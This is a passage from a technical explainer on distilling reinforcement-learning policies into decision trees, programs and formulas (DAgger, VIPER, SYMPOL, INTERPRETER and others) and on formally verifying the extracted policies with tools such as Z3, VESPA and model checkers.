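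The shorter list also doesn't explain the decisions on it. It might show that the policy's choice matters when the pole is tipping, but not which inputs made the policy push right. Pouget and colleagues suggest using the ranking to find the states where a simpler copy of the policy has to be most accurate. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues' tree-extraction method, VIPER, gives critical states more weight in training.

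## Converting the network into a decision tree or a program

Distillation can also turn a network into something readable, such as a decision tree, a short program or a set of formulas. The simplest method is to record what the network does in many states and train a tree to predict its actions, but the results are often disappointing. Later methods choose better training states, give more weight to the decisions that matter, or train the tree without a network to copy.

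### How small mistakes add up, and how DAgger corrects them

Suppose an engineer records a good cart-pole network over 100 episodes and trains a decision tree on the records. The network keeps the pole nearly upright, so the records contain few states in which the pole leans far to one side. Sooner or later the tree pushes the wrong way, and the pole leans further than in almost any recorded state. The tree was trained on few such states, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

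The damage grows with the length of the task. Suppose the tree errs on one step in 1,000 and never recovers from an error. On average, it keeps the pole up for about 394 steps of a 500-step episode, or 79%. In a 5,000-step episode, it would last only about 993 steps, or 20%. The tree's fidelity on the recorded states could be 99.9% in both cases.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects training examples from the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to:

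1. Run the network, record the states it reaches and the actions it takes, and train a first tree on these.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up which action the network would take in each of these states, and add the pairs to the dataset.
4. Train a new tree on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.

If the first tree lets the pole tip to 8 degrees, the dataset for the second tree includes the network's response at 8 degrees. DAgger therefore needs a network that the engineer can still run and a simulator in which a bad tree can fail safely. It also assumes that the network responds well in the states the tree reaches. If the network's training included few examples of a steeply leaning pole, the tree may learn bad actions from it.

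### VIPER step by step

DAgger treats all disagreements with the network as equally bad. In VIPER (2018), Bastani and colleagues instead use the network's Q-function to give each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here V is the network's value function, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst available action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and put the network in control for the first round.
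2. Run the current policy for M episodes, and pair each state it reaches with the network's action there.
3. Add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
5. Train a tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly looks for the input and threshold that best separate the actions. This tree is in control for the next round.
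6. After N rounds, compare all N trees and return the best one.

Step 4 is the main difference from DAgger. For example, the two actions might have Q-values of 10 and 9 in one state, and 10 and 0 in another. The network takes the better action in both, so both states have a value of 10, and their weights are 10 − 9 = 1 and 10 − 0 = 10. If the two states are equally common in the dataset, the second will appear about ten times as often in the training set. A tree too small to get both states right will tend to get the second one right.

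For a PPO network, which has no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. If the network chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1%, the state gets a weight of about 4.6, while an even split gets 0. The weight therefore measures the network's confidence, which is only a rough guide to how much the choice matters.

### What the weights have to do with return

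The weights come from an exact relationship between a tree's mistakes and the return it loses. Call V(s) − Q(s, a) the loss from taking action a in state s. It is zero if the tree agrees with the network. Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses over an episode of T steps add up, on average, to the whole difference in return:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(V_t(s_t) - Q_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\bigr)\Bigr] = V_0^{\pi}(s_0) - V_0^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$$

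Here π is the network, π̂ is the tree, and V_t and Q_t are the network's values after t steps of an episode. The states s_t come from episodes controlled by the tree.

The proof starts from the Q-value of the tree's action, which is the reward for this step plus the expected value of the next state. Each loss is therefore, on average, the value of the current state, minus the reward, minus the value of the next state. In the sum of the losses, the value of every state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the value of the starting state, which is the network's expected return, minus the rewards that the tree collects.

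Unlike fidelity, this loss ranks the two copies correctly in Bastani and colleagues' corridor. The copy that always walks left makes a single mistake, with a loss of 300. The copy that always walks right disagrees with the network in 99 states, but its total loss is less than 1.

VIPER's actual weights are cruder than this loss, because it weights each state as if any mistake there would be the worst one possible. With Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, choosing the second-best action instead of the best lowers the value by only 1, but the state still gets a weight of 10. In the corridor, a step down from an ordinary cell ends the episode with no reward, so nearly every cell has the same weight of 300. If VIPER had to choose between the two copies by their weighted mistakes, it would still choose the one that earns no reward.

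Bastani and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the lost return. After enough rounds, with high probability, at least one of the trained policies loses no more than T times the average weighted training error, plus a small term. The corresponding bound for DAgger includes an extra factor for the most return that a single wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, that can be the return from the rest of the episode. VIPER's bound is therefore much tighter if the copy is accurate in critical states.

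However, the theorem requires a convex loss, which roughly means that the error has a single valley, so steady improvement leads to the lowest point. A decision tree's error is not convex, because it jumps whenever a threshold moves past a training example or a question switches to a different input. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not cover the trees that VIPER trains. It does cover a related algorithm, Q-DAgger, when that algorithm trains policies with a convex loss.

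### The 2018 results and later checks

In the 2018 experiments, VIPER worked well without this guarantee. The most striking result was on Atari Pong, where the inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

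For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree achieved a return of 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189. But it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to understand.

Later experiments cast doubt on VIPER's advantage in size. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two ways of collecting data on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of equal size performed about equally. They suggest this might be because their network may not have provided good Q-values, because their trees used a different kind of question, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also found that VIPER and a simpler version of DAgger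 performed similarly when the trees had to be small. The weighting has a sound rationale, but an engineer shouldn't count on it to make trees ten times smaller.

VIPER converts the policy of one agent at a time. An extension called MAVIPER grows the trees of several agents together, accounting for what the other agents' trees are likely to do. This matters when agents have to coordinate, because a tree that copies its network perfectly may still work badly with the simplified behaviour of the others.

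### Training the tree without a network to copy

Imitation can miss the best small tree even when the network's policy is perfect. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, give an example on a two-by-two grid with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one question solves the task by going right in the left column and down otherwise. All actions are equally good in the goal cell, so a perfect policy may go left there. That policy uses three actions, so a tree with one question, which has only two leaves, cannot reproduce it. In their experiments, DAgger and VIPER found the best tree much less often when the original policy went left in the goal cell.

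An alternative is to train the tree directly on the reward. Topin and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that turns the tree's tests into actions. At the start of each decision, the agent has only the possible range of each input. It can test an input, for example whether x is at most 1, which narrows that input's range, or it can act in the task, which ends the decision and resets the ranges. If the agent's choices depend only on these ranges, its tests and actions form a decision tree. A reward or penalty for each test controls the size of the tree.

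The drawback is that the agent has to learn while most of the state is hidden from it. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, Q-learning, a basic algorithm for estimating Q-values, found the best tree for the four cells in only 3% of runs. It solved the ordinary task, with the full state visible, in 50% of runs.

Kohler and colleagues also trained trees with at most two levels of questions for a 200-step version of cart-pole. The best directly trained tree scored about 175, but the most common result was a useless tree that scored around 10. A typical tree trained by imitation scored 185, and the best VIPER tree scored 200. They recommend using imitation or fixing the tree's structure in advance.

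SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, takes the latter approach. It starts with a full seven-level tree and uses PPO to adjust each question's input and threshold and each leaf's action. A yes-or-no question has no useful gradient, because a small change in the threshold usually leaves the answer the same. SYMPOL therefore uses the hard yes-or-no answer to choose actions but treats the question as a smooth function when calculating how to adjust the tree. Afterwards, it deletes redundant branches.

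Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees of up to eight levels that imitated a network. Each figure is an average over five training runs and five test episodes per run:

| Task | SYMPOL | Imitated tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |

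After this clean-up, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, against 292 for the imitated trees. They clearly outperformed the imitated trees on LunarLander and Pendulum, though the LunarLander tree was still far worse than the network. Marton and colleagues stress that SYMPOL loses no information in conversion. This is true because there is no conversion, but the tree may still perform worse than a network would.

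Training a tree directly also guarantees that the tree people read is the policy the agent uses. In one test, an agent had to cross a small room with lava to reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree got a perfect score, but reading it showed that the agent mostly followed the wall and that the tree had no rule for finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it learned to look for the goal.

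### Programs that an engineer can edit

A tree is easy to write as a program, with an if-else statement for each question, but a program can also contain more complex expressions. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) define a small programming language for policies, train a network, and then search for a program in that language that imitates the network as closely as possible. On a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new situations. However, the user has to design a suitable language, because the search can only find programs the language can express.

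INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) needs less preparation. It trains trees with DAgger or VIPER's weighting, removes inputs that never change, and writes the best tree as a Python program. Its trees can also compare two inputs in a single test. In Pong, for example, it is important whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which a program can check by subtracting one height from the other. A tree that tests one input at a time would need many tests of the two heights to approximate the same rule.

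With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. Trees without the two-input comparisons scored far below the networks. On simulated robots, the programs matched the networks for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. For the games, the inputs were lists of objects and their positions, which another program read from the game's memory. The programs can't respond to anything missing from these lists, such as the walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

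Programs are easier to edit than networks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent gets points for shooting enemies but not for bringing divers to the surface, so it had learned to leave them underwater. The researchers added one line to the program that makes the submarine go up once it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

In Pong, the program sometimes used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's, because the two are almost perfectly correlated in training. This fails when the opponent stops following the ball. The researchers replaced the paddle variable with the ball variable, and the program then played equally well whether or not the opponent followed the ball. With a network, the same fix would usually require retraining.

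Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to assess Pong policies from four methods. INTERPRETER's program received the highest scores for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them and whether it acts for the right reasons. The study covered only one fairly simple game. Its participants were also used to reading code, so an operator without that background might find the programs much harder to follow.

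### Formulas for regions of the state space

Some methods output formulas instead of a tree. *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) introduces SILVER, which first computes the Shapley value of every input in many states, giving each state a list of contributions. It sorts these lists into as many groups as there are actions, finds states on the border between two groups, and fits a formula to that border. For cart-pole, the result is a single formula whose value is positive when the cart should go one way and negative when it should go the other.

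Li and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks with three training algorithms. They report that the formulas performed as well as the original networks and were more stable. SILVER suits tasks with few actions and simple borders between them. It is less suitable when states with similar contributions require different actions, because its groups then don't correspond to the policy's choices.

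Qian and Zhao's 2025 extension reduces this problem by labelling states with the policy's own actions. It also handles more than two actions and games played from the screen. In a user study, participants judged the resulting policies favourably on clarity and trustworthiness. But the surrogates for Atari games varied a good deal in quality, and the one for Ms. Pac-Man scored poorly, so a surrogate still has to be run to check how well it plays, even if people trust it.

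Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the state space into regions, each with a centre and a linear formula for the action. The policy finds the nearest centre and applies its formula. In one Mountain Car policy with three regions, the formula for the middle region is

$$F = -1.846\,x + 39.945\,v - 1.567$$

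where x is the car's position, v is its velocity and F is the force. At x = −0.573 with the car standing still, the force is −0.51, which pushes the car left and up the slope behind it. If the car passes the same point at a velocity of 0.02 to the right, the force is +0.29, which helps it build up speed. Near the top of the hill on the right, another region simply applies full force to the right.

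The method begins with one region and trains its formula on recorded actions. It then looks at states far from the centre and asks the original policy's critic, a network that estimates Q-values, how good the formula's actions are there. It groups the states with the lowest estimates, puts new centres in those groups, and trains all the formulas again. Deproost and colleagues compared this with a version that puts new centres in random places, using 20 runs of each:

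| Task | Network's return | Return, critic-driven | Return, random | Regions, critic-driven | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly helps by reducing the number of regions. On the first three tasks, the two versions had similar returns, with random placement slightly ahead on two. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the critic-driven version did better than the random one but still lost 28% of the network's return.

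Two features of the method may contribute to this loss. First, it trains only on states from the network's own episodes, so it doesn't correct for drift as DAgger does. Second, it ranks states by the Q-value of the formula's action and, unlike VIPER, doesn't subtract the value of the state. When the robot is already falling, every action has a low Q-value, so the method can add regions where no formula would help.

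### Pruning the tree after conversion

If a converted tree is too large to read, an engineer can remove branches, much as one removes connections from a network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees step by step. The conversion alone had very different effects on different tasks:

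| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The HalfCheetah tree lost 44% of its network's return, although Kohler and colleagues had matched their HalfCheetah network with a much smaller program. The two results come from different networks and different versions of the task, so success with one HalfCheetah policy doesn't guarantee success with another. The LunarLander tree outperformed its network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have been overfitted. The network's low return also left plenty of room for improvement.

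They compared three ways of pruning. One cuts the tree at a fixed depth, and another stops splitting groups of training states in which most states already have the same action. The third, which worked best on most tasks, uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return. Keep the change if the return has fallen by no more than a set amount and is still above a set minimum.
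4. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

After each change, the method also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour. On CartPole, it reduced the tree to six leaves and maintained its performance.

Step 3 protects branches that the tree rarely uses but that greatly affect its return. It does little to protect a branch for an emergency so rare that it never occurs in the test runs.

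The results for LunarLanderContinuous illustrate how unevenly return can change as a tree shrinks:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

With 32 leaves, the tree kept 87% of the average return it had with 1,024, and it scored higher than the trees with 126 and 116 leaves. Some of the branches removed in between may have lowered the score. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the scores of single episodes typically differed from the average by around 100 points. An engineer who picks the best tree from a long series will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, and should test it again on new episodes before using it.

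### Whether leaf count measures human understanding

Ringer and Tokic measure interpretability by the number of leaves. This is easy to compute and makes sense within a single series of pruned trees, because a person can read through 32 rules but not 1,024. It works less well for comparing trees with different shapes, since a balanced tree with 32 leaves reaches any action after five questions, while a chain-shaped tree with 32 leaves may need 31.

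How easy a tree is to understand also depends on the content of its questions. "Is the pole leaning right?" is easier to understand than a threshold on the difference between two joint velocities. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if the larger tree's inputs have clear meanings. Kohler and colleagues consider the difference between two positions easy to understand because it is a distance, but Deproost and colleagues think that questions that combine inputs are harder to read than questions about one input.

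Counts are even less comparable across different kinds of policy, such as regions in a Voronoi policy and leaves in a tree. The Voronoi policy for LunarLander has about 56 regions, and each region needs a separate formula for each of the lander's two engine controls. Each formula has eight weights and a constant, so the policy contains around 1,000 numbers, before counting the positions of the centres.

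Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to compare the simplicity of different kinds of policy more fairly. They distilled networks into about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. They then wrote the policies as simple programs in a common form and measured each program's running time and the space it needed, rather than counting nodes. No kind of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and return on every task, and a simpler policy sometimes had a higher return than a complex one.

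The common form is essential because running time otherwise depends heavily on the software. In the 2024 experiments, trees with 64 questions took 79 microseconds to choose an action when written as plain Python programs and 236 microseconds when run through a standard machine learning library, though the library version was no harder to understand. Even in a common form, running time and storage measure the computer's work, which is the same whether an input is obscure or familiar to a person.

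A more direct test is to show people a policy and a new state and ask them what the policy will do, as McCalmon and colleagues did with their policy graphs. Experimenters can record how often people are right and how long they take. Ringer and Tokic leave user studies to future work, so it remains unclear whether people can predict the 32-leaf lander's actions much better than those of the 1,024-leaf version.

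## Proving properties of the extracted policy

A decision tree with several hundred nodes is too large for a person to understand, but software can check it exhaustively. Bastani and colleagues developed VIPER mainly to make such checks possible. A proof about a tree applies to the original network only under strict conditions.

### Pong as a set of constraints

The simplified Pong game has five state variables: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and velocities, and the position p of the paddle at the bottom of the screen. The tree moves the paddle left or right or keeps it still. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step.

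To make the game suitable for a solver, Bastani and colleagues divide the state space into pieces, each with a simple linear rule for the next state. A piece combines one leaf of the tree with one case of the physics, such as a ball in open space or a ball bouncing off a wall. Suppose a leaf moves the paddle right by one unit and the ball is in open space. The rule for that piece is

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_x, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + v_y, \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + 1$$

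with both velocities unchanged. At a side wall, v_x changes sign, which is also a linear rule. If the pieces are S₁ to S_k and f_i is the rule for piece S_i, the constraint for one step of the game is

$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \bigl(s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = f_i(s_{t-1})\bigr)$$

The next state must follow the rule for whichever piece the game is in. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 leaves, so the number of pieces is manageable.

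A game can go on forever, and a solver can't handle infinitely many steps. The researchers therefore set out to prove that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen and moving down, it will be moving up again within 40 steps, which is enough time for the slowest ball to cross the screen twice. A falling ball can only turn upwards by hitting the paddle. It then bounces off the top and comes down through the upper half again, so the same result applies to every later descent.

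The solver, Z3, receives the constraints for all 40 steps and searches for a game in which the ball does not turn upwards in time. If no such game exists, the tree never loses. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

For the 31-node tree, this search produced the losing game described earlier, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the problem. The researchers also fixed it without changing the paddle. They traced the loss to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer one. Z3 proved that this version never loses either. Each check took less than five seconds.

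Since the original network did not have this flaw, extraction must have introduced it, even though both policies had perfect scores in tests.

### How far a state is from a different action

The Pong proof requires the rules of the game as equations, which the researchers did not have for the original Atari version. They could still check local robustness without these equations. A policy is robust at a state up to a distance ε if it chooses the same action even when every input is off by up to ε.

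Suppose a tree chooses "down" only when x exceeds 3 and y exceeds 1, and "up" everywhere else. At the point (2.5, 0.2) it chooses "up". To reach the "down" region, x has to rise by 0.5 and y by 0.8. Both inputs can change at the same time, so the distance to that region is the larger of the two changes, 0.8. Sensor errors cannot change the action if the error in each input is smaller than 0.8.

For a larger tree, the program computes the distance to every leaf ℓ with a different action and takes the smallest:

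$$\varepsilon(s_0) = \min_{\ell:\ a_\ell \neq \pi(s_0)}\ \min_{s \in \ell}\ \max_i \bigl|s_i - s_{0,i}\bigr|$$

s₀ is the current state, a_ℓ is the action at leaf ℓ, and i indexes the inputs. The computation took just under three seconds per state for the 769-node Atari Pong tree. At five randomly chosen states, the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The 7,967-node tree that DAgger needed for the same score took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so a smaller tree is easier to verify as well as to read.

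These distances are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of each input. The Pong tree receives positions, velocities and the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), and an error of 0.5 could be trivial for one of these and large for another. Robustness also doesn't mean that the action is right, since a tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but plays badly. And any policy that changes its action must have states close to the point where it switches, so a small distance is not necessarily a fault.

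### Verifying networks directly

In 2018, speed was one reason to extract a tree. Bastani and colleagues compared their method with Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks. They ran Reluplex on a separately trained Pong network at the same five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Networks are harder to verify because they usually have many more pieces. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is also piecewise linear, but each unit can double the number of pieces, so 300 units could in theory produce 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10⁹⁰.

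Modern tools avoid examining most of these pieces. They calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and split the region only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how the current tools performed in an annual competition. One test checks properties from the original Reluplex paper on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. When these properties were new, checking one took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

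The 2018 timings are therefore no longer a good reason to replace a small network with a tree. Even the best tools can still fail on larger networks. The winning tool settled only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult queries about image classifiers. Across the competition's main track, it also returned one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool returned 94.

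Most of these queries concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes such checks as the most mature kind of verification for reinforcement learning. Proofs about many steps are much harder, because they need a model of the environment and the number of possible situations grows quickly with each step. There are also no standard tests for comparing methods that attempt such proofs.

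A safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of states, can sometimes reduce a question about a whole run to a question about one step. If the set contains no unsafe states and no step leads out of it, a system that starts inside stays safe forever. The competition included 12 queries about certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. However, somebody first has to find a working certificate and a model of how the system moves.

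### What a ten-step proof leaves out

Bastani and colleagues also proved a safety property for a cart-pole tree trained to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. If all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, the pole stays within a chosen angle for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. Z3 needed only 1.5 seconds for the proof, but ten steps last just a fifth of a second at the usual step length of 0.02 seconds. Even the useless cart-pole trees in Kohler and colleagues' experiments lasted about ten steps.

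The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with linear ones, so strictly speaking it applies to a system that resembles cart-pole. The linear equations are accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but the researchers did not calculate how large the error could be.

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show how much a ten-step check can miss. They used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees and selected the three with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. All three passed the ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of the 21 trees safe for 200 steps. For 20 of them, they found actual episodes that fail before step 200. One of the three selected trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a failure.

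Keeping the pole up is also a weaker requirement than stability, which requires the system to settle at its target. Neither the tree nor the network in the 2018 study was stable, although both had perfect returns. The researchers therefore extracted another tree from a conventional controller designed for stability. They then found a Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system is at rest) for this tree. This proved that the pole settles from any start with all four variables within 0.03 of zero, again for an approximation of the physics.

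### VESPA: training on the verifier's counterexamples

When verification fails, an engineer can train another policy and hope that it passes. König and colleagues instead use the failures to improve the existing tree. They start with trees trained by SYMPOL, which never had a network to copy, but their method works on any tree that tests one input at a time. It repeats the following steps:

1. Represent all the allowed starting states as a box, with a range for each input.
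2. Cut the box wherever the tree switches to a different leaf, so that each piece has a single action.
3. Calculate where each piece could be after one step, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a box includes an unsafe state or the time limit is reached.
5. If a box includes an unsafe state, trace that part of it back several steps, and start half of the next training episodes from there. Then verify the new tree.

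In cart-pole, for example, a box might include pole angles from −0.01 to 0.03, and the tree might push the cart right only when the angle is above 0. Step 2 cuts this box into one piece where the tree pushes left and another where it pushes right. Step 5 traces failures back ten steps, because by the time the pole is falling, it may be too late to learn anything useful.

The new boxes can be slightly too large, so they may include states that the policy never reaches. If every box is safe, the policy is still proven safe, but a failed check can be a false alarm. False alarms were rare in Mountain Car, where the car must reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. The researchers split the starting positions into small regions, and 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a real failure.

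The study compares VESPA with an otherwise identical procedure that starts all its training episodes in the usual places:

| | Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | Mountain Car: runs with a full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 63.8 | 0 of 60 |
| Without counterexamples | At least 85.2 | 46 of 60 |
| VESPA | At least 92.7 | 53 of 60 |

Much of the improvement comes from combining extra training with rejecting any tree that verifies less well than the last. Counterexamples add to the improvement and save time. In cart-pole, VESPA got as far in two rounds of training as the other procedure did in ten. The cart-pole figures are minimums because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs, and no tree had a proof for all 200 steps. The average return also fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest that this is because the extra training episodes stopped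 at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps.

Retraining can also create new failures, because it may change the policy anywhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReachECO, which changes only the decisions that need changing. It works on policies that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each cell. When the verifier reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for other actions that would have avoided it. If there are none, it goes back another step and tries again, because a car close to an obstacle, for example, may already be moving too fast to stop. It then changes the actions in the affected cells and verifies the policy again. ReachECO produced policies that passed verification in three simulated control tasks.

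### A study of cooperating drones

Verification becomes much harder when several policies act at once. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, June 2026) applies it to teams of simulated drones. The drones share a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and have 200 steps to reach three targets. The researchers converted each drone's network into a decision tree, then used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability of events such as a collision.

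For five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of test states, and the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed a requirement on how the drones divide up their roles and another to reach all three targets at least half the time, since its probability of reaching them was 43.8%. For seven drones, the trees matched the networks in 96.8% of test states, and the estimated probability of a collision was 0.41%, which is close to the 0.38% found in simulation and below the limit of 1%.

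Over a full episode, a disagreement rate of 2.1% amounts to 0.021 × 200 = 4.2 differing actions per drone. Farooq and Iqbal give a limit on how much this could matter:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

Here p is the probability of a collision, H is the number of steps and ε is the disagreement rate. The reasoning is that the two policies behave identically until they first disagree, and the probability that they ever disagree is at most Hε. With the researchers' figures, the bound is about 4.2, or 420%, which they acknowledge is useless. If the tree's collision probability is 0.3%, guaranteeing one below 1% for the network would require a disagreement rate below 0.0035%.

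They therefore tested the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes. With five drones, collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. One reason may be that only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was nearby. The gap was larger for reaching all three targets, which happened in 48.2% of episodes with the networks, compared with 43.8% calculated from the trees. These simulations are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide, but an engineer could have run them without extracting any trees.

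The calculation for the trees is not a full proof either. A model of all the drones together would be too large, so the researchers checked each pair separately and added up the collision probabilities. If the probability for each pair is correct, the sum is at least as high as the true probability of a collision. But each drone also reacts to drones outside the pair. The researchers represented those other drones with a statistical model fitted to 1,000 recorded runs, so the probabilities for the pairs are only estimates.

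Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error is 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1% limit on collision probability. Adding it to the estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%, which contradicts their claim that the probability stays well below the limit. Even for five drones, which form ten pairs, the total would be 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1%.

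The figure of 0.08 is how much the overall collision estimate changed when the researchers halved the data for the statistical model. It is not a true worst case, and the actual error could be smaller or larger. The researchers don't claim guaranteed limits. They suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range, which they expect would raise the five-drone collision figure to about 0.8%.

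### When a proof about the tree covers the network

A proof about a tree also covers the network if the two choose the same action in every state that the tree can reach from the allowed starting states. Both policies then behave identically from every start, so whatever is true of the tree's episodes is true of the network's. They can differ in states that neither reaches, but agreement in 99.9% of the reachable states is not enough, because one different action can take the network into a state that the proof doesn't cover.

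If the number of states is small, an engineer can check that the extracted policy agrees with the network in each one. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to parts of transformers, the type of network behind language models. It checks a simpler substitute against the original on every input in a finite set, so a proof about the substitute also covers the original on those inputs. Another option is to convert the network into a decision tree that behaves in exactly the same way, using a method described in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023). The difficulty is size, because the result of earlier methods of this kind could grow exponentially with the width of the network's layers.

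A proof about the surrogate can also cover a network that doesn't match it exactly, if the proof allows for the difference. Suppose the surrogate steers a car at 10 degrees, and a verifier has shown that the network's angle is always within 2 degrees of the surrogate's. The safety proof covers the network too if it holds for every angle between 8 and 12 degrees and makes the same allowance in every state the car could then reach. The 2026 competition included checks of whether the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a set distance of a piecewise-linear approximation.

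Without such a connection, a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the network, even if fidelity on sampled states is high. A counterexample for the tree may not apply to the network either, but an engineer can easily check by running the network from the same starting state, as Bastani and colleagues did with Pong.

Deploying the tree instead of the network means the proof applies to the policy in control, even where the two disagree. Those disagreements can still reduce the return, so this option is unattractive for tasks such as LunarLander, where small trees often perform much worse than networks.

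The proof still depends on the model of the environment, and for many tasks nobody has the exact equations. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) learns a simplified model from data, and a simpler policy that runs on it. It also derives limits on how much the model and the original environment can differ, and these limits can be estimated from data with a chosen level of confidence. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) develops this approach further. Its guarantees carry over from the learned model to the original environment when the simpler policy is in control.

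## Checking the network itself with a probabilistic model checker

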